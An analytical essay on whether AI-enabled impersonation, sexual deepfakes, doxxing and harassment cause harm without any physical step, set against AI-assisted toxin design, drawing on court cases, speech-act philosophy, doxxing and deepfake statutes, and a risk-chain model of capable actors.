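# Why impersonation, doxxing and harassment need no physical step to cause harm

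## What the claim says

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video. Some people use them to impersonate real people, send abuse in bulk, or make sexual images of someone without consent (sexual deepfakes). Some also use them for doxxing, which means publishing a person's private or identifying information without consent, usually to expose that person to harm. AI systems can also help design toxins and pathogens.

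Misuses of an AI system differ in how much work remains after it produces its output. A fake image can hurt its subject as soon as she or her classmates see it, but a toxin design hurts nobody until somebody makes the substance and releases it. This difference is the basis for the argument that far more people can carry out misuse against a person if it needs no physical work.

### Two examples, from output to harm

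In March 2026 a juvenile court in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, put two boys on probation for making fake nude pictures of classmates and other girls. Both were 14 when they made them. According to CBS News' *Pennsylvania teenagers get probation after using AI to create fake nudes*, they admitted to making about 350 images of at least 59 girls under 18. Authorities and the girls said the boys took the source pictures from school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats and merged them with images of adults.

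The boys shared the images with each other on Discord, an online chat platform. In November 2023 one of them sent an image to a different chat room, made up of other students at the school. The district attorney's office said he did so "apparently in error" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). This brought the images to light, and somebody contacted a state tip line the same month. Girls later had to pick out their own faces for detectives. In court they described anxiety attacks, a loss of trust, trouble concentrating on schoolwork, and a fear that the pictures would surface again.

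Who took which step remains in dispute, since one defendant's lawyers say he neither used the generator nor shared any image. But none of the steps required training, or equipment that a teenager wouldn't have, and a picture seems to have reached other students by mistake.

The toxin example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina. While preparing a talk for Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on science and arms control, its researchers set their drug-design software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. It yielded 40,000 substances, including the nerve agent VX and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than VX. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of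 computational drug design, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such software. The researchers stopped there and tested nothing, so the exercise did not establish that any of the new molecules is poisonous.

Someone who wanted to hurt people with that list would still have to:

1. choose a candidate and find out whether the prediction holds;
2. obtain the ingredients and the equipment;
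3. make the substance;
4. store and handle it without harming themselves;
5. bring it to the victims and release it.

Margaret Kosal, a biosecurity specialist interviewed by Hunter (2024) for *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, says that making and safely handling such compounds takes materials and sophisticated expertise in chemistry and engineering. She thinks this is difficult even for known chemicals and harder for new ones, whose properties nobody has studied. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) add that chemists already know how to make the traditional warfare agents and have published part of that knowledge, so an attacker would find those easier to use than anything novel. If that is right, the software sped up a part of the work that was not holding attackers back. Outside experts consulted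 by Scientific American disagreed about how much this matters. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, said that such programmes have repeatedly failed to turn theoretical possibilities into practice. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, thought that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

### The argument in premises

The fake picture is a *person-directed output*, meaning text, image, audio or compiled information that is about, addressed to or posing as a particular real person. The *delivery step* is getting an output to the victim or an audience, for example by sending or posting it. An *execution step* is physical work that must follow an output before the output can harm anyone, such as making and releasing the toxin. Any step may be a *bottleneck*, meaning that it stops most people who attempt the whole chain. A *capable actor*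 is someone who could finish every step, whether or not they want to.

In these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. A person-directed output is itself the harmful thing or message.
2. Delivery uses means that ordinary people already have.
3. So no scarce physical skill, material or site stands between the output and the harm.
4. So more people can finish this chain than can finish one that contains an execution step.

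Here, "no physical step" means no physical act beyond those nearly everybody can perform, such as tapping a phone to send a picture. Some person-directed harms also depend on what other people do next. A scam call that uses a cloned voice costs the victim no money until the victim pays. Publishing a home address may frighten the person who lives there at once, but an assault at that address requires an attacker to go there.

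The first premise therefore fits some harms better than others. It fits the sexual deepfake and the threatening message closely, but it fits fraud badly because the output is only a means to a payment. A case at Radnor High School, also in Pennsylvania, is harder to classify. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) reports that freshman girls received messages one December night saying that a male classmate had made pornographic videos of them. One mother said that everyone at school was staring at her daughter the next morning. A district spokesperson said that nobody ever discovered the alleged images, though police charged a student with harassment. In this case, news of an output was enough to do harm, whatever the output contained. The harm's *completion point*, which could be when the output is made, sent or viewed, is a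 question for philosophy and law.

The second premise is well supported where victim and perpetrator know each other. In Germany, n-tv's *Wenn KI-Nacktbilder im Klassenchat landen* (2026) describes pupils forwarding AI-manipulated nude pictures in school chats. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reports that fabricated sexual imagery increasingly targets people with no public profile, often within schools and workplaces. A perpetrator in the same class or office has access to photographs of the target and already belongs to the group chat, while a stranger would have to find an audience that cared about the target.

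The premises also assume that a capable actor can get the output. For sexual deepfakes this assumption looks safe. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, reports that perpetrators could turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image within seconds, for as little as about 2,000 won. In one case from 2021, a middle-school student commissioned the picture online. Restrictions on computing hardware would not change this much. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that the model size needed for competitive benchmark scores had fallen more than tenfold in a year, and that capabilities once confined to the largest systems are now available on consumer devices.

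The move from the third line to the fourth assumes, without saying so, that the execution step really is a bottleneck in the weapons chain and that no non-physical step in the person-directed chain is equally hard. Computer intrusion gives reason for caution about the second assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) breaks a typical cyberattack into stages that run from reconnaissance through the exploitation of a software flaw to the attacker's final objective. Every stage can be carried out at a keyboard, yet most people have been unable to do it. The same report describes underground markets for ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. Those tools would be pointless if the lack of laboratory work were enough to make an attack easy. The argument therefore has to show for each harm that the remaining steps are easy, because being digital does not guarantee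 that they are.

The other assumption could weaken with time. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on capabilities, notes that cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers, may spread some of the specialised skills that have so far been barriers to weapons development. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the distinctive danger as a single automated system that combines knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution. It says that practical barriers to effective weapons remain. If such systems removed those barriers, the contrast in the fourth line would shrink, even with no change on the person-directed side.

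The conclusion is only about how many actors are able to do harm, not how many of them want to or how much harm each does. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's estimate that about 30,000 people in 2022 had the skills to follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus. A larger number of people able to make fake images would not mean greater total harm, because one released pathogen could kill far more people than any number of fake images could.

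### The Misuse Chain

The clearest existing scheme for comparing such sequences is the Misuse Chain, which Anderljung and Hazell devised in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) to help governments and developers choose where to intervene. It begins with an actor who needs certain capabilities to carry out the misuse. The misuse then causes harm by some route, such as exposing people to content, and others can then respond to the harm. Their shorter account, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, applies the chain to sexual deepfakes. A developer can limit capabilities by blocking its image generator from producing sexual imagery. A platform can limit the harm by identifying the pictures and preventing people from sharing them. Courts can respond by punishing offenders.

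Early interventions tend to block more legitimate use. For example, a model that refuses all text about violence also refuses to help with a violent novel. Anderljung and Hazell call this conflict the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They generally prefer to intervene later in the chain, but accept restrictions on capabilities when later measures fall short, the potential harm is severe, or the restriction would have little effect on legitimate users.

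Anderljung and Hazell observe that some misuses of AI need non-AI capabilities as well. The ability to design a novel toxin is a problem, they write, only if someone can then produce and distribute it. Export controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention reflect this, since they mostly restrict access to chemicals and their precursors, not information about toxicity. Anderljung and Hazell also give an example of a non-physical constraint. A propaganda campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic, and without them AI-written posts reach hardly anyone. Platforms could make such accounts scarcer by checking identity documents or charging a small fee. This could be a bottleneck for a campaign that needs thousands of accounts, but it would hardly hinder someone who wants to harass one person from the account they already have.

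Anderljung and Hazell place every capability, AI or not, at the start of the chain, because an actor must have them all for the misuse to succeed. The argument about physical steps puts the same requirements in order of time and asks which are still outstanding when the output exists. Their three case studies then look like this:

| Case | Output | What must follow before harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
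| Toxin prediction | A list of candidate molecules | Someone makes the substance and distributes it |
| Harmful images | A sexual picture of a real person, or a fake meant to mislead the public | Someone shows, sends or posts it |
| Spear phishing (a deceptive message tailored to one recipient) | A message that seems to come from a trusted source | Someone sends it, the recipient believes it and gives up information, and the sender exploits that information |

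Only the toxin case contains an execution step. Spear phishing still needs more to happen after the content is made than the image case does, and part of that is outside the attacker's control. In 2018 researchers built a system that wrote and sent tailored phishing messages on Twitter far faster than a person could, and in a small experiment about as many recipients clicked as with human-written messages. A click alone does not give the attacker a password. The system saved the labour of researching a target and writing the text, which comes before delivery.

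Anderljung and Hazell's advice follows the same pattern. For toxins, they think measures outside AI probably matter more than limits on the models, and they suggest that companies selling chemical synthesis screen their orders. For phishing, they suggest better filtering of incoming messages, because a fraudulent email can read just like a marketing email and a model cannot easily refuse to write one without refusing the other. For images, they propose watermarks so that platforms can recognise AI-generated pictures and label or remove them. They also note that doctored photographs used to take a long time to make and reached few people, and that the internet, rather than AI, widened their reach.

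*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. Its priorities for biological and chemical security include screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. For child safety and image-based abuse, it identifies the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and building safeguards that users cannot easily remove from the tools. Screening orders would not stop someone from making a fake picture, because making one does not involve an order that a supplier could refuse.

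### What different kinds of evidence can test

Philosophers and legal scholars can work out when a given harm is complete, and so whether the first premise is true of it. In the Lancaster case, prosecutors charged one boy separately with making, disseminating and possessing the images, according to the district attorney's statement on Crimewatch. Researchers can also examine the premise empirically, by showing people an output or surveying victims, to learn whether receiving the output hurts or whether the damage depends on what somebody does afterwards.

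Researchers can measure the size of the bottleneck in laboratory trials, where people attempt the physical work with and without AI assistance. Calculations can then estimate how many people would still be capable as the number of steps increases. Written tests are a poor substitute because they stop before the execution step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, used a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemical knowledge and cautioned that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational weapons capability.

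The best estimates of how many people are involved come from records of how many people use a tool and surveys asking whether people have made or shared such material. These count only people who were both able and willing, so at best they give a minimum for the number who are able. This method fails for weapons, because a near-absence of attacks could mean either that few people are able to carry them out or that few want to. Rising counts are also ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that better detection, as well as AI assistance, can increase the number of recorded cyberattacks. A single well-documented case can prove that a 14-year-old completed the chain, but case reports can't show how often others fail, because they are collected from cases that reached a court or a newspaper.

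## When a harm counts as complete, in philosophy and law

Philosophers of language distinguish speech that constitutes a harm from speech that causes one later. Criminal lawyers distinguish offences of conduct, which a person commits just by doing the forbidden act, from offences of result, which also require the act to have a certain effect. Both distinctions help determine when a harm is complete, but neither is quite the same as asking how many steps remain between an output and the harm.

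### Speech that constitutes a harm and speech that causes one

In his lectures *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker performs in a single utterance. The *locutionary* act is producing words with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as promising, ordering or warning. The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as persuading or frightening somebody. An illocutionary act needs what Austin called uptake, which means the listener must recognise what the speaker is doing. A speaker who shouts a warning in a language that nobody present understands has not warned anyone. Once the listeners understand the warning, the speaker has warned them, even if they ignore it.

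In 1993 Rae Langton used this scheme to argue that the act of saying some things subordinates people. One of her examples was a legislator in apartheid South Africa who enacts a rule that Black people may not vote. By saying so, the legislator ranks them as inferior and takes away their right to vote, before any official turns a voter away. The example depends on the legislator's authority, since a passer-by who said the same words would not take away anyone's rights. Langton extended the argument to pornography, and critics have asked what comparable authority a pornographer has.

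Mary Kate McGowan's later work relaxes this condition. She argues that ordinary speakers also change what is permissible around them, for example when one racist remark makes the next one acceptable in that group. In her account, speech constitutes a harm when it enacts a norm and the harm results from people following it. An employer who announces that the firm will not hire women enacts such a norm. An employee who merely persuades the managers that women work badly may cause as much discrimination, but the employee's speech does not constitute it.

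So a harm can be constitutive in McGowan's sense and still require other people to act. The argument about physical steps depends on a narrower kind of harm, one that is complete once the output exists or arrives.

A sender makes a threat as soon as the recipient understands the message, whether or not the sender means to carry it out. Fear is a perlocutionary effect, meaning a consequence of the threat rather than part of it. A recipient who laughs at the message has therefore still been threatened, though the threat may have done them little harm.

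A home address is a harder case because it is only a fact, and one that many people may already know. What someone does by posting it depends on the audience and the surrounding words. In its *Personal Data (Privacy) (Amendment) Ordinance 2021 Implementation Guideline* (2021), Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner describes people who posted the date and venue of a complainant's wedding on a forum and called on others to attend for "celebration". Taken literally, this was an invitation, but the complainant feared that it would incite people to disrupt the wedding. That fear did not depend on anyone turning up, and an actual disruption would have been a further harm that the post helped to cause.

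Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, draws on Langton to argue that making a sexual deepfake is already an act of subordination, because it bypasses the subject's authority to refuse. On a purely causal view, by contrast, the file does nothing to its subject until it causes distress, a damaged reputation or a lost job.

### Five completion points

Person-directed harms fall into five classes according to when they are complete.

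| Completion point | Example | Is the harm complete without anyone doing more? |
|---|---|---|
| On creation | Someone makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague and shows it to nobody | Philosophers disagree |
| On receipt by the victim | Someone reads a threat against them | Yes |
| On reaching an audience | Classmates see a fake nude picture of a girl in their year | Yes |
| After the recipient responds | A parent hears a cloned voice asking for money and sends it | No |
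| After a third person's physical act | A false emergency call sends armed police to the victim's home | No |

The claim that no physical step is necessary holds fully for harms that are complete once the material reaches the victim or an audience. *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* (Ornelas, 2026) describes Kelly, a refugee in Turkey who had done sex work for a time. A few days after an argument about politics, Kelly received fake nude pictures of themself, and a colleague was threatening to report Kelly to the authorities. Kelly was terrified, regardless of whether the colleague ever made the report.

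An audience can do harm without believing what it sees. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) cites a growing body of research that locates the central harm of deepfake pornography in making and circulating the image without consent, not in deceiving viewers. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) reach a similar conclusion about fakes of public figures. They imagine a politician whose opponents circulate a fake video of him having sex with a pig. Most viewers realise it is probably fake, but journalists keep alluding to it until he holds a press conference to deny it. Rini and Cohen think he is harmed even if everyone accepts the denial, because others have illegitimately forced him to speak. They call this *illocutionary harm* and compare it to the written self-criticism that the Chinese Communist Party demanded of its members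 under Mao. This harm occurs somewhat later than the first viewing, since enough people have to watch the video and ask questions. Ornelas reports a milder case, in which Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, publicly debunked a fake photograph of herself in a chemise.

When viewers do believe a fake, the worst damage may come from what they do next. Rini and Cohen recall an edited video from 2016 of Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, then governor of Jakarta. Somebody had cut one word from a speech, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran itself rather than his opponents' use of it. The video hurt his reputation as soon as people watched it, but he lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy only after a public outcry, when voters and a court acted against him.

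The claim that the output does the harm by itself fails for fraud and physical attack if the harm is the lost money or the injury, because someone else has to act first. The sender may still need no scarce physical skill, since the recipient makes the payment and the police have their own vehicles and weapons. But the sender is limited by how often other people respond as intended. Many people might still be able to carry out such schemes, but the simplest reason for thinking so, that the output is harmful by itself, no longer applies.

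A single output can also pass several of these points. Ornelas describes Annie, a sex worker from Poland, whose former girlfriend sent artificially "nudified" pictures of her to her family. The pictures then spread online. Because the original photographs showed parts of the house and the neighbourhood, people could work out the address, and Annie had to move and spent months in unstable housing. The exposure to her family was complete when they saw the pictures. She lost her home later, in response to the danger, and that loss did not require an attack.

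### Does an image that nobody else sees wrong its subject?

The dispute over whether a deepfake causes harm as soon as it is made centers on a thought experiment by the philosopher Carl Öhman, which Kirkpatrick retells. Someone makes a pornographic deepfake of a person from pictures that person posted online. The technology ensures that the maker cannot distribute the video and that nobody else, including the subject, can ever learn that it exists. Öhman thinks most people would still say that the maker has done something wrong. This needs explaining, because people do not usually condemn a private sexual fantasy about the same person.

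Öhman argues that deepfake pornography is part of a wider social system that reduces women to sexual objects, and that even a seemingly private video takes its moral significance from that system. Kirkpatrick accepts that this accounts for much of what is bad about the practice, but doubts that it identifies the wrong done to the individual. Kirkpatrick suspects most people would say that such a video also wronged its subject if he were a rich, white, heterosexual man.

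Other accounts appeal to rights over one's identity. Adrienne de Ruiter argues that people have a right to digital self-representation, which others violate by portraying them in ways that disregard their will. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue for a right not to have others tamper with one's social identity, based on an interest in controlling one's relationships. As Kirkpatrick points out, these accounts work for images that circulate. If nobody ever sees the image, the subject's social identity and relationships don't change. Story and Jenkins accept this, and conclude that making such an image and keeping it strictly to oneself is not obviously wrong in itself.

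Rini and Cohen describe a wrong, *virtual domination*, that doesn't depend on deception. Users of online forums ordered videos of particular actresses performing particular acts, treating real women as toys to arrange as they liked. The same wrong seems to occur with a private image, since its maker exercises the same power over the likeness. But the examples come from forums where men commissioned and traded the videos, so they cannot show how much of the wrong would remain if nobody else were involved.

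Kirkpatrick's own answer starts from wrongs that do no damage. A trespasser who walks through someone's house and leaves no trace still wrongs the owner. If Ann owes Ben £50, and Ben steals her chequebook and forges a cheque for that amount, he gets only what she owes him, but he wrongs her by taking over a decision that was hers. Kirkpatrick argues that people have the same kind of authority over their face and voice, and that a deepfake usurps it by making them appear to do things they never chose to do. Kirkpatrick therefore calls the wrong "constitutive, not causal". Private imaginings and artistic depictions such as drawings are exempt because they do not use a person's biometric features as raw material. But Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will see a private deepfake as an extension of fantasy, and that intuitions on this point have reached a stalemate.

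Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, tries to get further with an argument from photography:

1. Consenting to sex does not mean consenting to a picture of it. If a hidden camera films a couple in a rented flat, the wrong lies in the filming.
2. Making a sexual image of someone therefore requires that person's consent.
3. An image can be "of" someone because they are identifiable in it, or because it derives from a photograph of them. Both connections can survive editing.
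4. Adding sexual content to an ordinary photograph turns it into a sexual image of that person.
5. So making a sexual deepfake without its subject's consent wrongs the subject, whatever happens to it afterwards.

Benn admits that the third step has unclear limits. If a maker took a single pixel from someone's photograph to set a skin colour, the connection might be too weak to require consent.

The comparison with the hidden camera seems the weakest part of Benn's argument. The camera records something the couple really did in private, and Benn agrees that a deepfake does not violate privacy in that way. A critic could say that consent to sexual photographs matters because they capture real intimate events, in which case the requirement would not extend to deepfakes. Benn would have to reply that being the subject of a sexual image is enough to make consent necessary, and people who see private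 deepfakes as harmless fantasies are unlikely to accept that.

Even if Benn and Kirkpatrick are right that the maker wrongs the person depicted, it doesn't follow that the person is harmed. Benn says that the people depicted may be wronged without being harmed. The first premise of the argument about physical steps is about harm, so their arguments support it only if every wrong counts as a harm.

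McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) make a more practical argument for concern about creation in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, an expert opinion on options for law reform. They reject the comparison with fantasy because a deepfake is a file. The maker may share it on purpose or by accident, or somebody may hack into the device that holds it. Öhman's conditions exclude these risks, but they exist on ordinary phones, and in the Lancaster case one boy apparently sent a picture to the wrong chat. These risks are a good reason to treat creation as dangerous, but the harm from a leak still happens when the file leaks, not when it is created.

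The dispute probably matters little for the number of people who could do harm, since almost anyone who can make such an image can also send it. It matters much more for the number of victims, because it determines whether the subject of every hidden image counts as one.

### Where statutes draw the line

Hong Kong has both a conduct offence and a result offence for doxxing. Since 8 October 2021, a person commits the conduct offence by disclosing someone's personal data without consent, with intent to cause "specified harm" to that person or a family member, or recklessness about causing it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of HK$100,000. If the disclosure causes such harm, the maximum rises to five years and HK$1 million.

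Specified harm includes harassment and threats, bodily or psychological harm, harm that makes people reasonably concerned for their safety or well-being, and damage to property. The wedding post, one of the Privacy Commissioner's examples, caused concern about safety before anyone did anything more. In another example, people uploaded a car's number plate and registration details to social media, and somebody then damaged the car. The more serious offence can therefore cover harms whether or not they need a third person's physical act.

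The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. The offence therefore does not cover plainly unrealistic images, although victims report harm from those too. If the subject is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the subject did not consent to publication, and that the publisher intended psychological, financial or reputational harm or the publication caused it. The Act also excludes matters of public concern and things that the subject voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting.

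Because the harm can be either "intended" or "caused", this is both a conduct offence and a result offence. A man who posts a forgery to humiliate his former partner appears to commit it even if moderators delete the picture before anyone opens it. Either way, the maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the subject is under 18, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that harm occurred, but they must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Making a forgery and keeping it is not an offence under these provisions.

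The criminal provisions took effect as soon as the Act became law on 19 May 2025, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog. Platforms had another year to set up a process for removal requests. They must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request.

EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to criminalise creating sexual deepfakes and then making them accessible to the public without the subject's consent, where this is likely to cause that person serious harm. Creating a deepfake is not enough on its own. This standard of likely harm falls between requiring intent and requiring actual harm, so prosecutors would have to show that serious harm was likely, but not that it happened. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put the directive into national law.

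The law of England and Wales sets an earlier threshold. Under section 188 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a person commits an offence by intentionally sharing an intimate photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, someone who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they do. Prosecutors do not have to prove harm. PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the offence is more serious if the sharer meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification.

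Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create, or ask someone else to create, a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent. PHB notes that this applies even if nobody shares the image. Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill* traces the change to an Act of June 2025, which ministers brought into force in stages. The solicitor Helen Holder explains that the image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, and must appear to show an adult in an intimate state. A sketch that nobody could mistake for a photograph would therefore seem to fall outside the offence, which roughly matches Kirkpatrick's distinction between simulation and drawing.

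Some rules apply earlier, to the tools used to make the images. Under a provision headed *Purported intimate image generators*, the UK Parliament has legislated against making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply something for use in creating such images. The EU has taken a similar approach through product regulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The new prohibitions take effect on 2 December 2026. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, reports that they cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it to generate the forbidden material. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes this material as intimate images of people without their explicit consent and depictions of child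 sexual abuse.

The ban that negotiators provisionally agreed in May would apply to systems whose purpose is to make such content and to systems that reach the market without reasonable safety measures against it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A company could break the second rule before any customer had made a picture.

### What an early offence can prove

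Legislators often punish conduct that has not yet hurt anybody, such as attempted murder, so the British creation offence is not necessarily an official finding that a sexual deepfake harms its subject the moment it exists. Other deepfake offences can also be committed before anyone is hurt. In Britain, someone who asks for an image may commit an offence before there is any image, although under the statute's part on *Sexual Offences* the accused can escape conviction by proving a reasonable excuse for the request. In the United States, threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate or extort is a separate offence, though the threat itself may well frighten its victim.

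Weapons law also shows that banning an act early doesn't mean the act has already harmed someone. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them, but nerve agent in a sealed container hasn't yet harmed anyone. If an early ban did imply an early harm, the contrast between toxins and fake pictures would disappear.

Legislators may have other reasons to make an offence complete at an earlier point. McGlynn and Toparlak mention that treating sexually explicit deepfakes as illegal material would allow greater regulatory control. In Hong Kong the reason seems to have been the difficulty of getting convictions. Before the 2021 reform, prosecutors had to prove that a disclosure had caused psychological harm. The Privacy Commissioner calls this a relatively high threshold, and meeting it generally requires expert evidence. *Amendments to Hong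 Kong data protection law to cover doxxing*, by the international law firm BCLP, reports that the privacy regulator referred over 1,460 suspected criminal cases to the police, resulting in 17 arrests and two convictions.

The Hong Kong government attributed this gap to weaknesses in the law. Prosecutors had to prove harm, and BCLP's *Hong Kong PDPO Amended to Criminalise Doxxing* (2021) notes that they also had to prove where the discloser had obtained the data. Two convictions do not mean that only two of those disclosures hurt anyone, because convictions for a result offence reflect only the harms that prosecutors can prove, which may be far fewer than the harms that victims suffer.

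## How the number of steps affects the number of capable people

A step that remains after an AI system produces its output reduces the number of people who can cause harm only if some people fail at it. The size of the reduction depends on how many steps there are, how hard each one is, and whether the people who fail at one step would also have failed at the next. Biosecurity researchers have worked out this arithmetic for biological attacks, and it applies equally well to fake pictures.

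### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or from the handful of actors with extensive resources. In their model, an actor who intends to attack must succeed at each of N steps to cause a biological event.

The model gives each actor a level of power, x, and assumes that power follows a power law, meaning that the number of actors at a given level is proportional to x^−a, where a is a constant. If a is 2, actors with ten times as much power are a hundred times rarer. *Power Laws, Pareto Distributions and Zipf's Law* (Newman, 2005) uses the populations of US cities as an example of a power law, since the US has many small cities and very few huge ones.

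An actor's chance of getting through one step is

p(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 · tanh(g(x − x₀))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so the chance of success rises from almost 0 for very weak actors to almost 1 for very powerful ones. The difficulty of the step is x₀, and an actor with that much power succeeds half the time. The constant g sets how sharply the curve rises. If g is large, the step works like a threshold. If g is small, weak actors sometimes succeed by luck and strong ones sometimes fail.

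If an actor with power x has probability p(x) of completing one step, their chance of completing N independent steps of equal difficulty is p(x)^N. The number of actors at that level is proportional to x^−a, so the expected number of successes there is proportional to x^−a · p(x)^N. As power increases, x^−a shrinks and p(x)^N grows. Adding steps makes p(x)^N grow more steeply, so a larger share of the successes comes from powerful actors.

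A small example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors who each have a 0.1 chance at any step, 100 middling actors with a 0.5 chance, and one powerful actor with a 0.9 chance. The expected numbers who finish are:

| Number of steps | Weak | Middling | Powerful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.9 | 1,051 |
| 3 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.73 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.59 | 3.8 |
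| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

Weak actors account for about 95% of the successes when there is one step, but when there are eight, the single powerful actor is a more likely source than the other 10,100 actors combined.

*Who Should We Fear More* likewise reports that if an event occurs, the expected perpetrator is a very powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does the most to limit who succeeds.

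These results concern who is behind an event, given that one has happened. The argument about physical steps depends instead on the total number of people who could finish all the steps, which is in the last column of the table. Each added step at which anyone can fail lowers that total, and the number falls fastest among weak actors, who make up most of the population. So the model supports the argument's conclusion, provided that the person-directed chain really is shorter and its remaining steps are no harder.

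The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice, because one task can be split into three or three merged into one. The probability of each step has to change to match, or the count means nothing. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) use a version with seven steps to assess ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. They judge, subjectively by their own account, that ESM3 could make four of the seven easier. They read Sandberg and Nelson as showing that making several steps easier in effect shortens the chain.

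That is true if the easier steps become close to certain. If the chance of success at a step rises from 0.1 to 0.2, most people who reach it still fail. And if the hardest step is one of the three that ESM3 doesn't affect, most weak actors will still fail there. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that Peppin and colleagues think current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk.

### Montague's reply

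In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that for agents that could cause a global catastrophe, one step in the biological chain is vastly harder than all the others. He thinks such an agent must spread by itself and be new to the people defending against it.

Montague's reason is that nobody can tell from an agent's design how it will spread, because this depends mostly on the hosts and their surroundings. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 25 genes, while the people it infects have about 27,000, and their behaviour also matters. A developer would therefore have to test how the agent spreads in the real environment or something very close to it, which would be slow and expensive. Montague says this is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He doesn't think AI would change that, because the developer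 lacks data from the outside world, and reasoning can't replace it.

A reckless attacker could skip the testing, but Montague argues that a truly new agent would then probably fail to spread at all. If the attacker distributed it by other means, it would in effect be a chemical weapon, whose reach depends on how it is delivered. This argument doesn't apply to pathogens that already spread in nature. Montague accepts that these are dangerous, but points out that defenders know them too. If smallpox came back, for example, doctors would have vaccines and diagnostic tests, and officials would know from the first confirmed cases that they faced a global emergency.

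His multiples are uncertain, since he derives them from theory and says that empirical data are lacking. Even if he is right, his argument applies to how many people could cause a new pandemic, not to how many could poison a few victims with a toxin, because a toxin doesn't have to spread from person to person.

Montague presents his argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, but his summary of their conclusion is misleading. They state in their abstract that the likely perpetrator is highly powered, and that weak actors become the more likely perpetrators only as the number of steps falls. Montague instead says they argued that weak actors, though each is a small threat, together represent "the bulk of the danger". They also found that the hardest step does most to limit actors, yet Montague reports that they expected one much harder step to upset their conclusion. If spread-testing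 is as hard as he says, their model also predicts that a catastrophic attack would come from a powerful actor.

One hard step would have the same effect in a chain with no physical work. Making a convincing fake photograph may once have been such a step, and the next example shows what happens when a tool removes it.

### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that 10,000 people want to misuse an AI system against someone. The chance of obtaining the tool is 0.9, the chance of then making a usable output is 0.09, and the chance of delivering it is 0.9. The expected number who finish is

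10,000 × 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.9 = 729

Suppose another 10,000 people want to make a weapon. To keep the comparison simple, they face the same three probabilities, followed by three execution steps: getting the materials (a 0.1 chance), producing the weapon in a laboratory (0.05) and releasing it (0.2). Only one in 1,000 of the people who reach these steps completes all three, so the expected number who finish is about 0.73.

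A better tool then raises the chance of making a usable output from 0.09 to 0.9 in both chains.

| Chain | Finish before | Finish after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-directed output | 729 | 7,290 | 6,561 |
| Weapon with three execution steps | 0.73 | 7.3 | 6.6 |

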